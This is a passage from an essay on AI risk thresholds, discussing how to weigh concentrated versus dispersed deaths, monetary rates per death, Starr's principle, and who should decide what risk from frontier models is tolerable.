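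### Disagreements about values and power

Even people who agreed on every number could disagree about other things, such as whether 1,000 deaths in a single event are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. The single event may be worse because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a whole community and frighten millions of people who weren't there. But when deaths happen separately, people may not notice the pattern, so the cause goes on killing. Neither consideration justifies giving separate deaths no weight, as a severity cutoff does.

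A harder question is whether many small losses can outweigh one great one. The grading rubric's definition of catastrophe implies a rate of $10 million per death, which would make a million frauds of $5,000 each as bad as 500 deaths. Some people will find that obviously wrong. Others will point out that governments make this kind of trade whenever they decide how much to spend on road safety, and that refusing to choose a rate means choosing one without stating it. Starr's principle is a middle position, under which one person losing their life's savings counts for much more than thousands of people losing the same sum between them. A developer applying it would need to know who the victims were as well as how much they lost in total.

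The remaining dispute is about who should decide how much risk is tolerable, and the two sides are closer on this than their tone suggests. Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to decide, while Feakins and colleagues want users and regulators to have a say alongside developers. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that decisions about acceptable trade-offs ultimately require "inclusive public discourse", and none of the three claims that a company should have the final say on how many deaths are acceptable.

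For now, the companies decide how to treat most harms below the legal cutoffs. They have the staff, the test results and the power to delay a model, and somebody has to decide before each launch. But a developer benefits from excluding common harms from its framework, because it avoids delays and publishes fewer awkward figures. The users who bear those harms have no part in the decision and usually can't find out that anyone made it.
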